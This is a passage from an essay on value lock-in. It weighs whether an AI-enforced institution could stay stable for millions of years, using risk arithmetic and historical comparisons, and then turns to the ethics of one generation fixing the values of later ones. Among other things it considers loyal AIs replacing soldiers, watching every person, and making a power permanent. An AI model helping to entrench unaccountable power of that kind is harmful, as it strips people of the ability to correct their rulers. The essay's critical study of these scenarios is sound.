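The argument for permanence is weakest on alignment and drift, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. They are "somewhat less certain" about these than about storing values and preventing disruption. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Nobody has tested these safeguards on a learning AI for even a decade.

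### Would the old causes of instability end?

An institution with faithful agents could still lose power. The three examine why past governments fell or changed course, and argue that the same causes may not apply in future.

| Cause | Past example | Why it might end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign rivals on Earth |
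| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of communist parties in the Soviet Union and China | AI does not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | Inventors may eventually run out of major inventions, and a dominant power could control new ones before then |
| Rebellion | Armies have launched coups, or declined to stop them | Loyal AI could replace soldiers and police, and outnumber everyone else |

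Foreign countries can destabilise a government without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost eliminated guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no such comparisons or threats.

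Abolishing death may remove a smaller source of political instability than the fate of particular dictators suggests. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg calculated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, found that a dictator's death in office rarely creates an opening for regime change, because the system he built usually survives him.

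In his 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely and none has taken over the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan either, and their values often change greatly. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument requires a power that both keeps its values stable and conquers everyone else. He sees only one route to this, "foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it soon surpasses all of humanity combined, and he doubts that it will happen.

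In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a dominant institution exists and ask whether it could last, so their argument does not depend on foom (very rapid AI self-improvement). They suggest that rivals might create such an institution by agreeing to design AIs that represent a compromise between them and to arm those AIs to enforce it. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one, because AI progress would speed up further AI progress. These are reasons to take the possibility of a dominant power seriously, but nobody has shown that one will arise.

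Several powers might also lock in their values without any one of them dominating the others, through treaties that AI enforces. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill notes that the first settlers might need only the energy the sun emits in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

### Disasters, rebels and aliens

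Natural disasters would be a minor problem for an institution that already dominates the Earth. *AGI and lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying human civilisation this century. The main danger from asteroids and large volcanoes is that dust would block the sun and kill the plants that people depend on. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power instead, and keep copies of everything important all over the planet.

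Rebels would have to gather weapons or build a rival power without anyone noticing. In the most extreme case, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen at least sixfold each decade. If that continued, the cost after two decades would be about a fifth of the world's 2022 output, and AGI could make the world much richer.

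The three expect that much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a single attack might do more damage when one system runs everything.

Aliens are the exception, since they might already be stronger when the two civilisations meet. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue". The best models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of also put first contact billions of years away. Aliens are therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that lock-in could last a trillion years than to the claim that it could last a million.

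They call this part of their argument solid too, but it assumes that one institution already dominates the world and has as many loyal AIs as it wants. It therefore depends on the less certain step of making AIs loyal and keeping them that way.

### Do institutions decay?

An institution may gradually stop working even without enemies. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson warns that many complex systems decay as they adapt. When programmers add features to software in a hurry, for example, parts that were once separate come to depend on each other. Each further change becomes harder, until someone throws the program away and writes a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, though a ruler occasionally simplifies one, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

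Competitors can replace a company that decays, but a world government has no competitors, so the whole world would have to live with the result if it decayed. Bostrom made a similar point about singletons. People in a stagnant country can leave or copy their neighbours, but people under a stagnant singleton could do neither.

The data support Hanson only in part. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within a decade, often through mergers, and old companies were no more likely to disappear than young ones. Hanson accepts this but replies that older firms grow more slowly.

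States seem to fit his view better. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to last for millennia. The sample covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. None of those states could restore its founders or an earlier version of its civil service from a saved copy.

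Whether AI would escape decay depends on how much it has to adapt. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, Hanson notes that people can keep a simple, modular machine like a car in nearly original condition indefinitely by replacing worn parts, if they are willing to pay. A saved AI is even easier to restore, but restoring it doesn't help if the world has changed and the old version no longer works. An institution could prevent decay by stopping the world from changing, or it could keep adapting and accept some risk of decay. Nobody has yet shown how an institution could avoid both stopping change and risking decay for a million years.

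### The arithmetic of permanence

Small yearly risks add up for an institution, as they did for the mind that kept modifying itself. If an institution has the same chance f of failing each year, it survives n years with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For an even chance of lasting that long, f has to be about 0.69/n.

| Even chance of lasting | Largest yearly risk of failure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
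| 10 years | About 1 in 15 | A typical listed company |
| 1,300 years | About 1 in 1,900 | China's imperial exams in their developed form, from about 605 to 1905 |
| 1 million years | About 1 in 1.4 million, or 7 in 10 million | No known institution |
| 1 trillion years | About 1 in 1.4 trillion | No known institution |

An institution meant to last a million years therefore has to be about 100,000 times safer each year than a typical company. Its total risk from asteroids, rebels, hackers, drift, its own mistakes and everything else has to stay below 7 in 10 million a year. Ord's figure for natural disasters alone works out to about 10 in 10 million a year, which would leave only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. It therefore matters that an AI civilisation could survive natural disasters better than people can.

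When a design's yearly risk of failure is uncertain, using the average risk can greatly understate its chance of lasting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a design is sound, with a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw that raises the risk to 1 in 10,000. The average yearly risk is about 1 in 50,000. If every design had that risk, surviving a million years would be practically impossible. But a sound design would have a 90% chance of surviving that long, so the overall chance is about 72%. The builders couldn't quickly find out which kind they had, because even a flawed design would have a 90% chance of surviving its first thousand years.

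Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say this possibility deserves at least a 20% probability. These are judgements about whether someone could build such a society, so they don't imply a 20% chance that anyone will.

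### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution that is secure for only a short time at first could still become permanent by repeatedly extending that time. In MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity, a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. Whether the government becomes permanent depends on how quickly its risk of failure falls from one period to the next.

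| Risk of failure in successive periods | Survive 5 periods (310 years) | Survive 10 periods (10,230 years) | Survive 20 periods (10.5 million years) | Never fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on | 79% | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, and so on | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the first row, the government becomes much safer in any given year, because the same 10% risk covers twice as long each time. One regime in eight lasts 10 million years, but that isn't enough for permanence. In the second row, the government looks nearly as safe as in the third for the first few centuries, but it is certain to fail eventually. A government can last forever only if the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. In the third row they add up to 20%, because each risk is half the one before.

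Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons why the risk might fall quickly. An institution could learn from experience how to design more stable AIs, and much of the work, such as setting up a system for inspecting AIs, would only need to be done once. Rulers would also have a selfish motive to seek stability. If AGI caused decades' worth of upheaval in a single year, they would need much more stability just to survive their own natural lifespans. MacAskill adds that if medicine let them live indefinitely, they could expect to enjoy their power forever.

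The history of states suggests the opposite pattern. In Scheffer and colleagues' data, a state's yearly risk rose for 200 years, which covers the first four periods and part of the fifth. The yearly risk was roughly level after that, so each period would have been about twice as dangerous as the one before, because it was twice as long. No state with that pattern of risk could have reached escape velocity. To reach it, an institution run by AI would have to age differently from all of these states, and the only reasons to expect this are arguments about how such an institution would work.

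If it did differ, the decisive moment could come long before anyone had the technology for permanent lock-in. MacAskill thinks America's founders may already have made some of their values last for an extremely long time. They wrote liberal principles into a constitution that has survived for more than two centuries. If the United States develops superintelligent AI first and builds those principles into the institutions that the AI enforces, the founders will have influenced the distant future in a way they would have liked. Their influence would owe a good deal to luck, because many other people and events would have had to contribute.

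Escape velocity also strengthens one of Hanson's criticisms. MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries in a "long reflection", safe from disaster and free to debate what is good, before it does anything irreversible. Hanson thinks that any central power strong enough to protect this debate and limit competition between nations could bring about lock-in. If such a power lasted even three centuries, it would have five of MacAskill's periods to make itself harder to remove.

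## Is tighter control over later values harder to justify?

A power that locked in its values would decide what billions of later people care about without their permission. Parents also shape their children's values without permission, though on a small scale, and most people think they may raise a child to be Catholic, vegetarian or patriotic. If it is wrong for a clinic or a government to shape values this way, the reason must be something other than the lack of permission.

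### The parity argument

Supporters of genetic selection often argue that parents already shape their children's characters through upbringing, so doing it through genes needs no separate justification. Rueda (2021), in *From Self-Determination to Offspring-Determination*, notes that people have always influenced their children before birth, for example by choosing a partner or eating well during pregnancy. He imagines a failed violinist and a mediocre athlete who pay a clinic to give their children the talents they lacked. He compares them with parents who pay for an expensive business school so that a child can take over the family firm. Rueda doubts that the expectations these two sets of parents create differ in kind rather than in degree.

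A difference in degree can still matter, though. Making a child practise the violin for ten hours a day differs only in degree from making her practise for one. And if shaping a child's genes is like shaping her upbringing, that gives us a reason to judge both by the same standards, but it doesn't show that either meets them. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, compares genetic enhancement to private tutors, tennis camps and exam coaching, and criticises all of them as "hyper-parenting".

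Genes are also still a weak way to influence values, so the objections to genetic selection matter more if the technology improves.

### Can the child answer back?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks choosing a child's genes is different in kind from raising her. Parents talk with a child as they raise her, so she can argue with them and eventually reject what they taught, but she can't argue with a genetic choice they made before she was born. Once she learns of that choice, she may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. Habermas makes an exception for treating serious disease, because parents can assume that the child would have agreed.

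Rueda replies that a fetus can't object to its mother's diet either. He adds that preventing deafness might change who a person becomes more than improving her memory would, and that she might thank her parents for both. A child with a quick temper can also learn patience, so she can partly resist a disposition even if she can't argue with the people who chose it.

Agreeableness is a harder case for Rueda because it affects how willing a child is to object. Parents who choose an agreeable child make it slightly more likely that she will accept their choice, so her lack of complaint would be poor evidence that they chose well.

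Selecting an embryo also differs from editing one. If the couple had chosen another embryo, they would have had a different child, so the child they have can't say they replaced her original temperament. But this doesn't excuse every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) describes Marie, who is taking a drug that would give any child she conceives now a withered arm. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without the defect. Many people think she should wait, even though the child she would have now has a life worth living and could not have had a better one.

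### An open future

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that parents should keep a child's options open until she is old enough to choose among them. He was writing about upbringing, including religious education, so his principle limits teaching as well as genetic selection. But no parent can keep every option open, since a girl who spends her childhood training as a swimmer will probably never be a ballerina.

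Rueda thinks selection could make children more autonomous, and gives four reasons. It could give them more options to choose from. It could improve abilities that help with almost any plan, such as memory, patience and self-discipline. A specific talent, such as a musical one, would give a child a real opportunity without obliging her to use it. Selection could also help people reflect on their desires and act on their conclusions. For example, an addict may want a drug but also want to stop wanting it. Someone less prone to addiction would find it easier to live as she thinks best.

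These reasons support selecting for abilities much more strongly than selecting for values. A good memory is equally useful to a butcher and an animal-rights campaigner, but concern for animals is a burden to the butcher. Agreeableness falls in between, since it helps people get on with colleagues but makes it harder to report them for cruelty.

The couple also want their descendants to care about animals mainly because that would help animals. Rueda mentions a principle called procreative altruism, which favours choosing traits that benefit other people. If the principle extends to animals, it supports the couple's choice. But that choice also makes the child partly a means to her parents' ends, which is what Habermas and Sandel fear.

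Sandel objects mainly to the effect on parents. He accepts that no child chooses her own genes, but thinks parents who try to master "the mystery of birth" lose their humility and openness to whatever child they get. Rueda replies that parents could select an embryo and still love the child unconditionally, and that complete respect for what nature gives would rule out preventing congenital disease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics accuse both Sandel and Habermas of exaggerating the likely effects of enhancement.

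The objection Rueda takes most seriously concerns parents' expectations. Suppose Hannah's daughter becomes one of the best swimmers in the country, then wants to give it up to study art. If Hannah paid a clinic for that talent, she may find it harder to let her daughter stop. Parents who spent $50,000 on ranking embryos might also find it harder to accept a quarrelsome child when they had expected an agreeable one. Rueda thinks more evidence is needed on whether parents would put more pressure on such children. He wants clinics to tell parents plainly how little a genetic score guarantees.

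The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worries about later generations too. He compares genetic modification to a tattoo that a child can never remove and has to pass on to all her descendants. Rueda answers that later edits could reverse earlier ones. The effect of choosing an embryo also fades by itself over the generations.

### Lewis on the power of one generation over the next

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued more generally that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. The owner of an aeroplane, for instance, can refuse to carry other people or can bomb them.

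Lewis applied this to time as well. Each generation has some power over the next, and limits the power of earlier ones by rebelling against tradition. If one generation learned to give its descendants whatever values it liked, all later people would be weaker, however good their machines, because that generation would have decided how they used them. A few hundred people within that generation, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would probably make the decision for everyone else.

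Lewis thought ordinary teachers were different because they were bound by the morality they taught. He compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper raising chickens. The conditioners couldn't use morality to decide which values to produce, because they would be deciding what later people counted as moral. He expected them to fall back on whatever they happened to want.

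In *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this warning seriously because AI could put people alive today in a similar position. He notes that even a very inclusive decision would involve a small fraction of the people it affected. If 8 billion people voted and 8 trillion later people lived with the result, the voters would be about 0.1% of the total.

But Carlsmith thinks Lewis's argument proves too much, because it implies that if there is no objective morality, every parent who teaches a child to share is a tyrant. A small child has no settled values to consult, so her parents can't avoid helping to form her values.

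Carlsmith also rejects the idea that one generation's power must reduce the next generation's freedom. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and chooses Bob. When Bob gets a machine that can make either paperclips or joy, he makes joy, as his creator predicted. Carlsmith thinks Bob is as free as anyone else, since nobody threatens him and everyone's values have causes. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain would be very different, because she already has values and doesn't want to lose them.

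This argument is better at showing that Bob is free than at showing that his creator did nothing wrong. Carlsmith himself mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Each copy would be as free as Bob, yet the dictator would still seem like a tyrant. One explanation is that he has made sure nobody exists who might disagree with him.

Carlsmith also points out that today's AI training is less like creating Bob than its defenders suggest, because developers repeatedly alter a system that already exists. If that system matters morally and comes to have values it wants to keep, further training may be more like altering Alice.

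### The case against fixing values

If the Romans had been able to lock in their values two thousand years ago, slavery would still be normal, and crowds would still watch people and animals die in the arena. Many Romans were confident in their morals, as many people are today.

John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty supports a general version of this argument. People have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should act on their best current views but protect their ability to change them. Even if a society holds ten independent moral beliefs that each have a 90% chance of being right, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is wrong.

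A weakness of the Roman example is that we are judging the Romans by our own values. A Roman might have seen the same history as a long decline. The example is more persuasive if the Romans would have rejected slavery after learning more and thinking longer. If values only drifted, neither the Romans nor we would have any particular reason to welcome the values of later generations.

Schliesser points out that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting lock-in resulted from conquest, and thinks this should discourage people from attempting lock-in. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) objects that MacAskill and his movement act as legislators for humanity without its consent. This is a good reason to consult living people more widely. But future people can't consent to our shaping their values or to our leaving them alone, so their lack of consent isn't a reason to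 prefer either choice.

### The case for fixing some of them

A society that kept every option open would keep the option of bringing back slavery. The people it might enslave have good reason to want that option closed, even if closing it slightly limits what later voters can decide.

MacAskill argues that some restrictions keep other options open. In a passage quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His examples include protecting free speech and stopping any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* adds that he favours fairly free migration, so that people can leave societies they dislike.

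Prospect's reviewer agrees with MacAskill that people should secure broad habits of reason, reflection and empathy rather than a particular political or religious morality. These habits are not neutral either, because they favour the couple over a sect that values obedience and discourages argument. Any procedure for revising values will make some values more likely to prevail.

MacAskill's ideal is the long reflection, with centuries of debate before anyone locks in values or settles other star systems. He wants values to spread through reason, empathy and persuasion rather than through birth rates or economic growth, since growing faster doesn't make a society morally better.

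MacAskill has since proposed starting with much shorter periods. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), he suggests that the country leading in AI could pause development for a month, then decide whether it needed longer. Or it could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution, which might last only a year. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a particular end state, and with protopianism, which fixes one problem at a time.

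According to a summary of the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill sees the American Constitutional Convention as an example of locking in a process rather than an outcome. The example shows how hard it is to separate a process from its outcome, since the convention's constitution protected slavery.

The debate wouldn't have to end in agreement. MacAskill also imagines people with different ideas of a good life trading and compromising until the result is good enough for everyone. The couple might worry that "everyone" would leave out animals, which can't bargain.

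### Who would protect the debate?

Hanson thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger that whoever protects the debate could lock in values. He expects competition to make values converge eventually, but thinks they would converge much faster under a central power that regulated competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much, so the world might accept this risk for little benefit.

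Suppose such a power has a 1% chance each decade of making itself permanent. The risk is 3% over thirty years and 26% over three centuries. This favours MacAskill's newer proposal, provided the short periods do end. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that a constitution renewed for a month, then a year, then longer could become a gradual lock-in.

MacAskill objects that leaving everything alone would let cultural evolution decide how the future goes. The ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest. Foragers lost out to such competition when farmers took their land. Delay may also close off options. In an earlier essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimated that the expected variance in how good the future will be would fall by about a third this century.

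Carlsmith argues that anyone who steps back leaves later values to chance, natural selection and other people who are still trying to influence them. He sees no reason why these influences should always be more legitimate than that person's own. Nature produced parasitic wasps and smallpox as well as kindness. He accepts that being shaped by nature is less likely to involve domination, because domination requires someone who dominates. People who think domination is wrong in itself therefore have a reason to prefer competition to control, even if both would do equal harm.

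### Changes that people make for themselves

The researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones by whether people can determine the change for themselves. A man might volunteer at an animal shelter because he hopes to care more about animals. He can reflect on how he is changing, and he can stop. If an app secretly manipulated him into caring more, he would not have that control.

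On this account, it is wrong to cause illegitimate changes in values and also wrong to prevent legitimate ones. A government that banned books, travel and new communities would be preventing legitimate changes, even if it left everyone's mind alone. Ammann argues that someone designing a society without knowing their own place in it would want everyone to be free to develop their values.

She also describes how people can lose this freedom without anyone forbidding anything. Measuring a value draws people's attention to what the measure covers, and they stop noticing what it leaves out. Schools that focus on grades may neglect curiosity, for example. An AI that screens job applicants by fixed criteria will miss good qualities that the criteria omit, whereas a human recruiter might notice them and change the criteria. If a law defined kindness to hens by the size of their cages, inspectors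 might never notice that the hens were bored.

One objection is that people don't want their deepest values to change at all, only their views on how to achieve them. But few people know exactly what their deepest values are. The couple might discover after years of thought that they care about suffering rather than meat. If they had already locked in a ban on meat, they would have locked in the wrong value.

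Ammann's account is hard to apply to babies and embryos because they can't direct or refuse a change. It is more useful for judging what happens afterwards, including whether a child can question her upbringing and later citizens can change the rules they inherit.

### Means, precision, reversibility and reach

The means of influencing values matter most when someone already has values of their own. Carlsmith is happy for people to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons, even if he would end up with the same view. Adjusting neurons bypasses a person's reasoning. An embryo has no reasoning to bypass yet, so this objection applies to altering a person but not to creating one.

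Precise influence isn't wrong in itself. The father who searched school bags for ham sandwiches had very little control over his children's values, but he would be harder to defend than a gentler parent who reliably raised kind children. Imprecision, though, gives later people some protection from their ancestors' mistakes. Lewis was glad that real mothers and children had frustrated the plans of educational theorists such as John Locke, who wanted children to wear leaky shoes.

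A choice is reversible only if later people have the power to undo it and can see why they might want to. The right to amend a constitution offers little protection if schools have taught every voter never to consider an amendment.

The reach of control matters partly because wider control leaves fewer alternatives. Suppose a hundred families each choose their own way of raising children, with a 10% chance of a serious mistake. On average ten families get it wrong, and their children can see from the other ninety that there are better ways to live. If one government chooses for all of them with the same 10% risk, the expected number of families harmed is still ten. But if the government is wrong, all hundred are harmed and nobody has a better example to copy.

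Tighter control is therefore harder to justify mainly when it affects many people who can't correct its mistakes. A precise choice that later people can easily undo may need less justification than an imprecise one that they can't undo.

### Three cases

| | Religious upbringing | Embryo chosen for agreeableness | Constitution enforced by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Example, teaching and ritual, starting before the child can object | Choosing which child will exist | Law and force |
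| Precision | Fairly high for the label, lower for conviction | Low with today's scores | Potentially very high |
| Can later people undo it? | Usually, unless leaving costs them their family | Not their genes, but upbringing can change how they behave | Only if the machines allow it |
| Reach | One household, or a community | One family, unless most parents choose the same trait | Everyone under it |

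A religious upbringing is usually easy to defend because the child will meet people with other beliefs and can leave the religion as an adult. It becomes harder to defend if the parents keep the child away from outsiders, teach them too little to earn a living elsewhere, and cut off relatives who leave. Parents who do this may restrict their child's future much more than parents who choose an embryo for its temperament.

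Choosing an embryo for agreeableness using today's genetic scores has a small effect on one person. If the scores became much more accurate, parents would have more to justify, because children chosen this way might be much less inclined to question their parents. If most parents in a country made the same choice, few people might object, even to selecting for agreeableness.

The constitution needs by far the most justification. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join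 the United States in the project. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements came into force four years later.

Machines could make such an expiry date more credible by enforcing it against rulers who wanted to stay in power. But if every protection needs renewal, people may lose the good ones too. If a ban on slavery had a 95% chance of renewal every 20 years, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting two centuries without a break. A sensible compromise might make a few protections permanent, such as bans on slavery and on abolishing elections, and let everything else expire. Forethought particularly recommends temporary rules for questions people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have.

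The couple would still have to decide where a ban on slaughterhouses belongs. If killing animals for food is like slavery, the animals need permanent protection, especially since they will never be able to vote. The couple's opponents could reply that the temperance campaigners were just as sure about alcohol.
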